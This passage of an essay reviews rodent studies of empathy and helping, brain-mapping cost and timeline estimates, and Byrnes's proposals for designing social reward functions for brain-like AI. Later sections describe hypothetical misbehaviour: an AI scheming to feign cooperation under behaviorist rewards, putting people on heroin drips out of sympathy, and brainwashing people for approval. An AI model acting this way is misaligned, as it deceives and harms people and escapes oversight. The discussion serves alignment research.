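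Neurons with this property are called mirror neurons. Earlier studies had found them in the primate cortex, but it was unclear whether those cells were needed for the actions they represent. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the mouse cells also control aggression.

Of the behaviours in these experiments, attack is the closest to a fixed act. The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that silencing the ventromedial hypothalamus abolishes attacks between males, and that stimulating it makes them attack females and even inanimate objects, which they gain nothing by defeating. But the cells are more than a switch for attack. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* explains that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus also encode how strong an emotional state is and how long it lasts.

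A mouse watching a fight might be catching the fighters' anger, or he might be getting ready in case he has to fight next. Yang and colleagues did not study how watching affected the mice, but they speculate that it helps them learn to fight better. Careaga's *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* quotes a scientist who doubts that "mirror neurons" is the right name, because the evidence on this brain area is about producing behaviour, with little about thought.

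Researchers could test the readiness explanation by showing the spectator a fight that poses no threat to him, then a threat without a fight, such as a large male pacing behind the divider. If the cells responded only to the threat, their activity would be little evidence that the spectator shares another animal's feelings. Even if he did share the fighters' anger, that would be no basis for kindness, so an AI with the same mechanism might join a fight as readily as stop one.

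### Mice and their unconscious companions

Li Zhang and his colleagues at the University of Southern California began one set of helping experiments after they noticed by chance that a mouse paid intense attention to a companion unconscious from an anaesthetic. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the mouse first sniffs and grooms its companion, then bites the companion's mouth and pulls its tongue, stopping when the companion begins to move. These actions open the airway and speed recovery. When the experimenters put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse usually removed it, according to Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*. The mice had never met an unconscious companion before, so the behaviour is probably innate.

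Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found much the same behaviour and worked out why it wakes the other mouse. Ten anaesthetised mice with a bystander got back on their feet sooner than nine without one. The researchers then imitated the bystander by pinching anaesthetised mice. Pinching the tongue shortened recovery, but pinching the back or hind paw did not. Signals from the tongue reach a brainstem area that promotes wakefulness, and blocking this pathway removed the benefit.

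Several teams have looked for the helper's motivation, and each found a different brain area. Sun and colleagues showed that the behaviour requires oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus. Cao and colleagues could increase or reduce it by controlling a pathway from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward. Sun, Wu and Hong, in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (2025), identified the medial amygdala as the area that registers the companion's unresponsive state. These findings are compatible, since a single behaviour can need many areas, but other findings conflict:

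| | Sun and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dead companions | Mice tended them too | Mice did not tend them |
| Companions and strangers | More intense actions in familiar pairs | No clear difference among males, but females tended strangers less |

The disagreement over whether mice tend dead mice affects how to interpret the behaviour. If they do, they are probably reacting to stillness. If they tend only living mice, they must be using some sign of life, such as warmth or breathing, and the case for a rescue is a little stronger.

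Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, offers a more down-to-earth explanation for the findings of Sun and colleagues. The unconscious and dead mice were lying on their backs, which mice rarely do, while the "sleeping" mice used for comparison lay on their bellies:

| Companion | Posture | Grooming and mouth contact |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised | On its back | Frequent |
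| Dead | On its back | Frequent |
| "Sleeping", apparently sedated | On its belly | Rare |
| Awake | Standing or moving | Rare |

Arakawa argues that an upturned face and an open mouth may simply prompt grooming, and that a mouse grooming a mouth will pull at whatever it finds there. Sun and colleagues observed that the behaviour stops when the companion recovers, but a recovering mouse also turns over, so this doesn't rule out Arakawa's explanation. Posture explains less well why the tongue-pulling begins only after the companion has been still for a long time. An easy test would be to give mice the same dose of the same anaesthetic, then lay some on their backs and others on their bellies. If the mice on their bellies got little attention, Arakawa would probably be right.

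Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago, accepts that the behaviour is real but told Scientific American that the mice are curious and investigating. Zhang's team says it ran experiments to rule out curiosity and the desire for social contact. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, who studies helping in rats, thinks the findings support an innate circuit that acts for the benefit of others. She may be right about the circuit, but an innate response that wakes a companion could evolve without the mouse intending that result, and even Zhang's team is cautious about intention.

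The observer may also help to relieve its own distress. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025) reports that meeting an anaesthetised mouse distresses the observer and that this distress prompts the rescue-like behaviour. Helping also reduced the observer's stress, according to Neuroscience News. The anaesthetised mouse presumably feels nothing, so the observer must be reacting to something about it other than distress, even though the response resembles affective empathy.

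Pain gives a cleaner test of shared feeling. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, studied mice whose cagemates were in pain. Observers whose stress matched their cagemate's groomed the cagemate and licked its injury. The hormone vasopressin, released by neurons from the hypothalamus, excited cells in the amygdala. Those cells drove the care through the ventral tegmental area, part of the brain's reward system. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what the instinct route needs, because another animal's pain leads to care and the care is rewarding. But the observer may only be treating its own stress. The review *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* concludes that rodents catch each other's emotions but that it is unclear whether they know whose distress it is.

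Testing whether mice can learn a new way to help would reveal more than another video of one pulling an unconscious companion's tongue. Suppose an unconscious mouse breathes anaesthetic gas through a mask, and its companion can press a lever that replaces the gas with air. Tongue-pulling has no effect while the gas is flowing. An animal with only a fixed act would keep pulling the tongue, whereas one with a learned goal of helping could discover the lever and use it. A second lever would lower a screen between the two mice. If the helper chose the screen as readily as the air, it probably wanted relief for itself.

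### Freeing and feeding a companion

Work on rats that free each other comes closer to this test, because opening a door is not innate behaviour for rats. The review *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes an experiment that Bartal and colleagues introduced in 2011, in which one rat could open a door to release another from a trap. They took the door-opening as a sign of empathy.

In 2014 Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed trapped strangers of a strain they had lived with, but not of an unfamiliar strain. Rats that had grown up with another strain helped that strain and ignored their own. Byrnes cites this work, which fits his idea that a friend value sets the direction of the reaction. That value seems to depend on upbringing, as it would if rats came to treat others as friends after enjoying their company.

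The selectivity also makes some simpler explanations less likely. A trapped rat might make an unpleasant call that stops when it gets out, but a rat that only wanted silence would also free unfamiliar rats, provided they called as often as familiar ones. An interest in doors wouldn't explain the difference either. The helper might still want contact, since rats may prefer the company of the kind they know. Experimenters can check for this by releasing the trapped rat into a separate space, where the helper can't reach it.

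Interest in the equipment does seem to explain a similar result in mice. In *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* (2019), mice freed cagemates from plastic tubes by gnawing through paper lids. They got faster over ten daily tests, as if learning to help, but the researchers concluded that they were interested in the tube. A dose of oxytocin, which might have made them more helpful, had no detectable effect. *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes*, a related study, calls the behaviour only "helping-like" because an act that benefits another animal can have selfish or unselfish motives.

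Byrnes also cites a 2015 experiment by Cristina Márquez and colleagues, who let rats choose between food for themselves alone and food for both themselves and a partner. The rats tended to choose food for both, but only when the partner showed that it wanted the food. They learned this choice, and it required no sacrifice because the chooser ate either way. The simpler explanation is that a partner straining towards one side of a maze draws attention to that side. Making the generous choice slightly less rewarding for the chooser would show how much it values the partner's meal, much as the coupling weight does in Yoshida and Man's simulations.

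### From mice to people

The mouse experiments, which mark cells with a virus and switch them on with a laser, depend on altered genes, implants and, usually, the animal's death. Researchers therefore have to study the human hypothalamus with much less precise methods. Even in mice, the tools are cruder than they sound. Cornelius Gross, a neuroscientist at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, told Cashin-Garbutt (2018), in *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour*, that switching whole groups of cells on or off essentially breaks the circuit. He would rather adjust the strength of a connection and leave the rest intact.

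Gross added that the human hypothalamus is so small that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual way of measuring activity in the human brain, can't readily detect its activity. Scanners with stronger magnets (7 tesla instead of the usual 3) can resolve details of about a millimetre. This is enough to distinguish one part of the hypothalamus from another, but a cubic millimetre of brain still contains thousands of neurons. In Liu and colleagues' mice, the isolation cells and the reunion cells are in the same nucleus and do opposite things. If people have a similar arrangement, one group would become quiet as the other became active, and a scanner that measured their combined activity might show hardly any change when a lonely person met a friend.

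Electrodes can record from single cells, but surgeons implant them only when a patient needs treatment. Surgeons have recorded from individual neurons in the hypothalamus while implanting electrodes in some people with severe cluster headaches. Those electrodes target the back of the hypothalamus, but the preoptic cells that control parenting and the need for company in mice are at the front. Social behaviour is also hard to study during an operation.

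People are also harder to study because they may not act on an urge to comfort or attack someone. Gross explains that parts of the cortex can suppress instinctive fear, that these connections exist in primates too, and that control over instincts grows around adolescence. To detect such urges, researchers would have to measure the hypothalamus directly or find a reaction that the cortex doesn't control, such as the pupil widening in Byrnes's proposed test.

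Studies of other primates can help show whether the rodent findings apply to people. According to the 2026 review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, damage to the medial preoptic area stops female rats from retrieving and grooming pups, though they can still move and perceive normally, and researchers have found similar effects in mice, sheep and marmosets. Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*, linked one part of this area to marmosets' tolerance of infants in their care. Since marmosets are primates, people may well have inherited a version of the same circuit. But damage shows only that a brain area is necessary for care. Building the drive into a machine would also require working out which signals the cells receive and what they do with them.

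## Cell atlases and wiring maps

To copy a social drive into a machine, engineers would need to know which cells produce it, how those cells connect and what makes them fire. Neuroscientists collect these facts separately. A cell atlas lists the cell types in a brain region, usually identified by gene activity and location. A connectome maps which neurons connect to which through synapses. Both are normally made from dead tissue, but an activity record has to come from a living animal because it shows when neurons fire.

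A cell atlas lists the type and location of each cell in the brain, a connectome maps which cells are connected, and an activity record shows when cells signal each other. Together, the three could teach us a lot about the brain, but they still wouldn't tell us what the signals mean.

### Atlases of cell types

Atlases are the furthest along. In 2023 Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle sorted about 4 million cells from the whole mouse brain into 5,322 clusters. According to *Asterisk*, Fei Chen and colleagues found in another mouse atlas that year that a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A preprint, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), describes the same pattern across recent atlases and explains it using Byrnes's division of the brain. On this view, the cortex and cerebellum have most of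 the neurons but grow by repeating similar modules, while the Steering Subsystem needs many different parts.

Byrnes's theory predicts this pattern, but so do other theories. The hypothalamus also regulates temperature, sleep, blood pressure, stress, hunger and lactation, as Columbia University's *Researchers at Columbia's Naomi Berrie Diabetes Center Illuminate the Complexity* explains. Those functions might require many cell types even in an animal with no social behavior. The atlases are therefore good evidence that genes specify much of what these regions do, but they tell us little about how much of it is social.

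Columbia's researchers produced an early single-cell census of the human hypothalamus. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) is a larger atlas, covering 433,369 cells. Most of the human neuron types had counterparts in mice, with some notable exceptions. *Transcriptional conservation and evolutionary divergence of cell types across mammalian hypothalamus development* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also describes both shared and divergent types in several mammals. These comparisons matter because Byrnes has "serious concerns" that the drives behind human sociality differ even from those of chimpanzees. Researchers can now look for human versions of the cells that control parenting or the need for company in mice, without implanting electrodes in people.

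A matching cell type might still do a different job. An atlas can't show what a cell type does, and finding out takes a lot of work. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) made an atlas of one part of the mouse hypothalamus, the paraventricular nucleus, and identified genes that mark the cells projecting to particular places. When they silenced one of the marked types, the mice gained weight. They used the atlas to choose which cells to target, but they needed the intervention to learn that those cells help make a mouse feel full. Most of the hundreds of cell groups that Byrnes counts have not been studied this way.

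### The wiring maps that exist

The largest complete connectomes are of fruit flies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the map of a female fly's brain published in 2024, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through microscope images, and people spent 33 working years proofreading the traces, which means correcting the software's mistakes.

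In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons. Reported counts of their connections range from 125 million to over 300 million, perhaps because the reports count synapses differently. The Russian news report *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) explains that researchers can follow a path from the cells of the eye, through a male-only type of neuron involved in courtship, to a neuron that controls movement. Researchers looking for a social instinct in a mammal would like to trace it in the same way.

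A wiring map by itself can predict more than one might expect, judging by a simulation that Shiu and colleagues built from the female fly's map. They gave every synapse in the brain the same basic strength and set that strength using what was already known about feeding. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions about feeding and grooming were correct. But these behaviours follow short paths from sensation to movement. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), points out that most of the simulated brain was silent and that the virtual fly did no socialising or learning.

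Mammals are much harder to map. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Francis Crick had called this task impossible in 1979, according to Lab Manager. The block contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, according to *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. The team recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into about 25,000 slices. The project took seven years and covered about a five-hundredth of the brain.

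That five-hundredth is in the cortex, the part of the brain that matters least to the instinct route. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes argues that a map of the cortex, much like the parameters of a trained AI model, mostly shows what one animal learned and little about how it learned. The wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, is largely innate. He therefore thinks connectomes would do more to explain motives than to help people build powerful AI. He wants researchers to understand the Steering Subsystem before anyone can copy the cortex.

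In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne write that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Existing maps of the brainstem are partial. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 reconstruction of about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses from the brainstem of a young zebrafish. A simple model of that wiring correctly predicted how the neurons' firing varies with eye position in recordings from 20 other fish. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* (2026) describes mouse neurons traced from the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem area, including the longest brain cell yet measured in a mouse. Tracing a neuron's branches shows which regions it reaches, but a connectome would also show which cells it contacts there.

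### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome doesn't directly show how strongly one neuron affects another in a living brain. The maps described above were also made from greyscale electron microscope images, which give little information about which chemicals a cell releases or which receptors detect them. A newer method, expansion microscopy, may supply some of this missing information. Researchers swell the tissue with an absorbent polymer until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. They can then stain particular proteins to identify each cell's type.

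Neuropeptides are a bigger problem for wiring maps. These signalling molecules can drift away from the cell that releases them and act on any cell with the right receptor, so two neurons can communicate without a synapse between them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that flies have about 50 neuropeptide genes, that zebrafish brains contain more than 100 neuropeptides, and that few tools can track them in living animals. The neuropeptides oxytocin, vasopressin and galanin all appeared in the mouse experiments on helping and parenting. A wiring map is therefore likely to miss a good deal of the signalling in the regions Byrnes most wants mapped.

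Neural activity is hard to record on the same scale. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, sampling each one roughly once a second, and are now mapping the wiring of the same fish. In mice they can follow about a million neurons, but only near the surface of the brain. The hypothalamus is at the base, so Liu and colleagues had to implant a lens to see its cells. Schons expects recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain infeasible even after proofreading is largely automatic.

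Wiring and activity together don't show what a signal means. For the cells that Liu and colleagues found in lonely mice, a connectome could show that one group inhibits another, and a recording could show that the two groups are active alternately. Researchers had to take a mouse's sister away and bring her back to learn that one of the groups represents being alone.

### Looking for the social attention reflex with a map

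Byrnes's social attention reflex is a good test of how useful a map would be. Suppose a mouse's hypothalamus and brainstem contain 300 cell groups, any of which might control the reflex. Testing them one at a time, at six months each, would take a laboratory 150 years.

Byrnes's theory puts limits on how the right group can be wired, so a connectome would shorten the list. The remaining numbers are invented:

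1. The reflex responds to other mice by smell and by sight, so the group should receive signals from innate detectors for both. Say 90 groups receive signals from the smell detector within two synapses, and 30 of those also receive them from the face detector.
2. The reflex turns attention away from the mouse's own body, so the group must be able to influence whatever controls the flow of bodily signals into the cortex. Say 8 of the 30 can.

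The laboratory now has four years of work instead of 150. But a group that reacts to any large animal could have the same wiring, since a cat also has a smell and a face and is worth attending to. The researchers would have to record from all 8 groups while the mouse meets another mouse, a predator and a piece of food. If one group responds only to the other mouse, whichever sense detects it, they should then switch that group on while the mouse is alone. If Byrnes's theory is right, the cortex should briefly respond less to signals from the mouse's own body, such as a slight stretch of its stomach. If they silence the group and let another mouse in, the cortex should respond to those signals as usual.

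The map could also count against Byrnes's theory if it shows no group with the right inputs and outputs. He could reply that a neuropeptide carries the signal, so for the test to be fair, he would have to say beforehand which connections must be synapses.

The fly map gives some idea of how much narrowing is realistic. Its 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion ordered pairs in which the first neuron could directly affect the second, but only about 0.01% of these pairs are connected by a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a proposal by Pospisil and colleagues to measure only those 2 million or so pairs. That works only if neurons rarely influence each other without a synapse between them, which neuropeptides again make doubtful.

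Comparing male and female brains is another way to shorten the list. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the male and female maps differ in 498 places: 289 neurons found only in males, 71 found only in females, and 138 found in both but with different shapes and connections. These are probably counts of neuron types. About 90% of the male-only ones use one of two genes, *doublesex* or *fruitless*, so someone studying courtship would start with them.

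Marblestone and Payne want to do this with mammals, whose social instincts differ in more interesting ways. They propose mapping a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. The results would be hard to interpret because a vole differs from a mouse in many ways besides pair bonding, and with only one vole, nobody could tell which differences belong to the species and which to that individual. Comparing several prairie voles with several meadow voles, close relatives that generally don't form pairs, would be cheaper and cleaner.

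### When a whole mouse map might arrive

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in 500 cubic millimetres. The main public effort to map it is BRAIN CONNECTS, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme with $150 million for 11 projects, according to Google Research. Harvard's project, which Google is helping with, aims to map 10 cubic millimetres, including the hippocampal formation (NIH grant abstract, *BRAIN CONNECTS*, 2024). The Allen Institute is mapping a block of the same size, and NIH lists its grant as running until August 2028. Both projects are meant to show that the methods work, rather than to map a whole brain by that date.

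*Scaling up connectomics*, published by the medical charity Wellcome in 2023, set a goal of mapping the wiring of a whole brain in 10 to 15 years. It estimated that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 working years with the technology of the time. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, was much more optimistic. He runs E11 Bio, a non-profit that makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode so that software can recognise pieces of the same neuron in different images.

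| Who made the estimate | Whole mouse connectome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | 2033 to 2038 | $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, as Schons reports |
| An engineer from the Princeton laboratory behind the female fly map, commenting on Byrnes's essay | In about ten years, which is "somewhat optimistic" | Not given |
| Payne, December 2024 | By the end of 2029 | At least 100 times less than with electron microscopes |
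| Marblestone and Payne | Two years after funding starts | $150 million for all five brains |
| Schons, 2026 | About five years | About $100 million |
| NIH's programme, as Schons describes it | Infrastructure for a whole map by 2033 | Not given |

The most optimistic dates come from people with a stake in the technology. Payne runs E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched it. They know the methods better than most critics do, but they are seeking funding to use them.

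The cheaper estimates have some support, though. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's $7–21 billion would fall to roughly $90–260 million. Payne says expansion microscopy can do the imaging at a tenth of the cost, which would add $20–30 million and bring the total to $110–290 million, close to Schons's figure. To reach the $30 million per brain that Marblestone and Payne propose, the barcodes would also have to remove most of the remaining proofreading.

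The starting figures are uncertain, however. Schons writes that a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to proofread. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take about 1.4 million working years, 14 times Wellcome's estimate.

Payne's date is easier to check than most, because he planned to increase the volume he could image about tenfold each year. To reach 500 cubic millimetres by the end of 2029 at that rate, E11 Bio should reach about half a cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. If it is far short of that, it will not meet the 2029 target.

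Byrnes's hope that a mouse map is years rather than decades away therefore looks reasonable, if someone pays for it. The early 2030s seem more likely than 2029. Getting from the map to an explanation will take longer. In 1986, researchers published the first wiring map of a worm with about 300 neurons, but there is still no good working model of the worm. Schons blames a shortage of activity recordings, since the best ones cover only half of the worm's neurons. Marblestone writes in the *Asterisk* essay that testing Byrnes's theory would probably take several large mapping projects and more than a few years.

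### Primates, people and AI forecasts

Byrnes went further in his essay on connectomics, writing that he was "not crazy to hope" for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. When the Princeton engineer objected, Byrnes replied that he only meant this was not completely impossible. The engineer thought a primate map might be feasible within a few decades.

The primate date now looks very unlikely. The macaque project in the Allen Institute's *projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* traces the long-range connections of hundreds of thousands of neurons, far short of mapping every synapse. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and Schons puts a first human connectome at about $100 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human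 brain. A human map in the 2030s would need another large fall in cost and a very generous funder.

Whether any of this comes before human-level AI depends on whose forecast is right. In one of the faster forecasts, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluation group METR put one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, meaning that it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. At that doubling rate, the time horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, a working year, in the second half of 2028. This is a crude extrapolation from a measurement that METR considers unreliable above 16 hours, and succeeding at half of such tasks is not the same as human-level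 AI. But if it is even roughly right, very capable AI will arrive before anyone has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain.

The slow forecasts leave much more time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On this forecast, researchers would have perhaps 15 years to study a mouse connectome before AGI, and a human map might arrive in time too. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so it would be unwise to rely on having that long.

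The fast forecasts mostly extrapolate from the progress of language models. If that progress levels off, as Byrnes expects, there will be more time for mapping, and the maps will be more useful to his plan. The worst case for the plan is that someone invents brain-like AI soon, while the hypothalamus is still largely unmapped.

Fast AI progress might also speed up the mapping. Schons doubts that it would help enough, because so much of the work is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. But Payne attributes more than 95% of the cost of a mouse map to proofreading, which AI has started to take over. More money could also speed up the remaining imaging. Wellcome's plan had 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and 100 could in principle do the same work in one year.

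The hypothalamus may be a better first target than a complete brain. It makes up only a few per cent of a mouse's brain, so much of it could fit in a block of 10 cubic millimetres, the size that Harvard and the Allen Institute are already attempting to map. The block would cut off many of the inputs from the cortex and the senses, which researchers would have to trace separately. But the map would still cover the place where Byrnes would look first for the social attention reflex, and it could be ready years before a map of the whole mouse brain.

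## Programming social drives without a complete brain map

A map of a whole mouse brain is probably years away, but work on the instinct route can start without it. A reward function is code, so anyone who can write down how a social instinct might work can put it into a simulated agent today and watch what the agent does. The map matters for the separate claim that human brains work the same way.

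Whether people have the circuit Byrnes proposes still matters to an engineer. He wants to borrow from human instincts because at least a few people turn out wise and kind, which suggests that such a design can work. Suppose his circuit makes simulated agents helpful, but a brain map later shows that people have a different one. Engineers could keep using his circuit, but they could no longer cite people as evidence that it works outside a simulation.

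### From neuroscience to reward functions

Byrnes turned from neuroscience to reward functions in 2025. He had just published his sketch of the compassion circuit and expected diminishing returns from more neuroscience. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he says the alignment work that followed went much more slowly, because plenty of existing experiments bear on questions about the brain but nobody has a brain-like AGI to experiment on. At the end of the year he still didn't know what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do. For 2026, he planned to write pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and to work out which parts people could test in advance.

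In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, published in December 2025, he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can transform the result. A program like AlphaZero gets steadily better at winning Othello if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but steadily better at losing if those signs are swapped.

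*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a paper on Sony AI's website, supports part of his complaint. According to its abstract, experts typically design rewards by ad hoc trial and error, looking for one that improves performance on the task and helps the algorithm learn faster. But in a reply to a reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes counted several existing lines of work as part of the field, including curiosity rewards and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

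Byrnes doesn't expect an agent to become prosocial unless its reward function leads it there. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026), he argues that if MuZero, another game-playing program, received zero reward at every step, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows only that a learning agent needs some reward, which might not have to be social. An agent rewarded only for surviving could learn to help others if it depended on them, as Christov-Moore and colleagues hope.

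### Rewards for what an agent believes

Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the penalty applies only to lies that are detected. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion to his December essay, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that such rewards eventually lead a capable AI to scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave.

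He thinks human social drives are different because they can respond to a thought. If you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleased at once, though nothing outside your head has changed.

In his theory, the short-term predictors that make people jump at the word "spider" allow this because they sit upstream of the reward. If an agent's reward function reacted only to visible spiders, the agent would gradually learn that hidden ones are fine, and it could avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. With a predictor upstream, believing that a spider is nearby triggers a real penalty. In the same way, believing that a distant friend is suffering can keep hurting.

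A test of Byrnes's theory needs an agent whose reward depends on what it believes about its partner. The basic food-sharing experiments don't meet this requirement, because their reward depended on the Partner's true energy.

### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes divides the output of his compassion and spite circuit into four kinds of reward. They depend on whether you see the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you:

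| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published on 8 July 2026, he considers what these rewards would do in an AI. He assumes that someone has already built a powerful, ruthless, brain-like AGI and that its programmers have asked him what to put in the reward function.

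Sympathy reward would work poorly on its own. An AI that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce displeasure might strap everyone to tables and attach them to heroin drips. Byrnes relies on approval reward to guard against this. People who want their friends' approval get into the habit of imagining how their friends see them, and he thinks each such moment brings a faint reward. Over time this becomes pride in, say, being honest or respecting other people's wishes, which can motivate people even when nobody is watching.

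But approval reward could go badly wrong, since a powerful AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes debates this risk in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, and concludes that virtuous motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

The optimist also argues that there should be a range of strengths at which sympathy does some good without crushing everything else, since overwhelming sympathy puts people on the drips and weak enough sympathy does nothing. The pessimist grants this but says the argument isn't conclusive. One reason is that a strength that is safe given the AI's current options may be unsafe once it has new ones. Suppose that leaving a woman to live as she wishes gives the AI 10 units of approval reward and 5 of sympathy, while the drip gives it no approval and 100 units of sympathy. The AI will choose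 the drip once the weight on sympathy exceeds about 0.105, where the two options score about the same (10 + 5 × 0.105 ≈ 100 × 0.105). If the AI then invents a drug ten times as pleasant, the limit falls to about 0.01.

Byrnes hopes to start from something the AI likes for its own sake rather than from the approval of particular people, since an AI can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He compares this to a man called Bob who loves the taste of wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AI that hated being confused might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Byrnes thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way himself. He admits that the plan sounds convoluted and that some of its details are hazy, so a programmer couldn't implement it yet, whereas sympathy reward is much closer to something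 that could be written in code.

### What a programmer would have to build

The notes list three things that an AI would need for human-like social drives.

The AI must have labelled concepts of human emotions, so that the reward function can find them. Byrnes considers three ways to do this. The AI could have emotions of its own and learn to label them, as he thinks people do. It could learn about emotions by watching people on YouTube, and programmers could then search its network for the right concepts. Or programmers could build the concepts by hand, which he suspects is unworkable because the hard part is connecting them to everything else in the world. He leans towards the second option.

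The AI needs a habit of applying those concepts to people. This requires something like the innate detectors for faces and voices, which ordinary machine learning can already supply. Byrnes would probably tune them to people and not to animals, because people mostly want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them. That qualification should worry anyone who cares about farm animals. He would also make it rewarding for the AI to pay attention to people.

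*Situations that trigger the rewards.* Videos can trigger the sympathy reward, but the approval reward requires live people who react to the AI. Programmers could choose whose approval the AI wants by using a classifier to recognise those people. Byrnes notes that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire.

A brain map might help most with the labelled concepts. All three approaches would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which doesn't exist yet. Byrnes thinks a complete human connectome and a lot of interpretation might provide one. But a simulated agent with one or two feelings doesn't need such a model.

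Writing the code also shows what the theory leaves out. A program needs a rule for deciding who is a friend, and Byrnes doesn't have a complete one. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, his essay on approval reward, he says that, as far as he knows, scientists haven't identified the neurons that represent friend and enemy. He guesses that they form two groups that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. In one of his examples, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi. Alice's brain moves Beth towards "enemy" because Beth is making her evening worse, but he says he hasn't worked out the mechanism in detail.

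The example came up because a reader doubted that approval reward could explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Punishing someone earns approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign of the punisher's values, so the reward alone doesn't explain how the practice starts. Byrnes answered that it starts with ordinary anger at people who get in the way. People then learn that anger at a behaviour signals disapproval of it, and they begin to show anger to impress those they admire. The reader found this plausible. A simulation could test it by giving one population of agents approval reward alone and another both approval reward and the anger mechanism. If the reader and Byrnes are right, only the second population should start punishing harmless violations.

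Programmers would also have to decide whether to include spite. They could easily remove it by fixing the friend value above zero for everyone, and Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea. He argues that an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that an agent that learns to recognise others' feelings from its own might not understand an emotion it has never had. In that case, the AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

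### Simulations with social rewards

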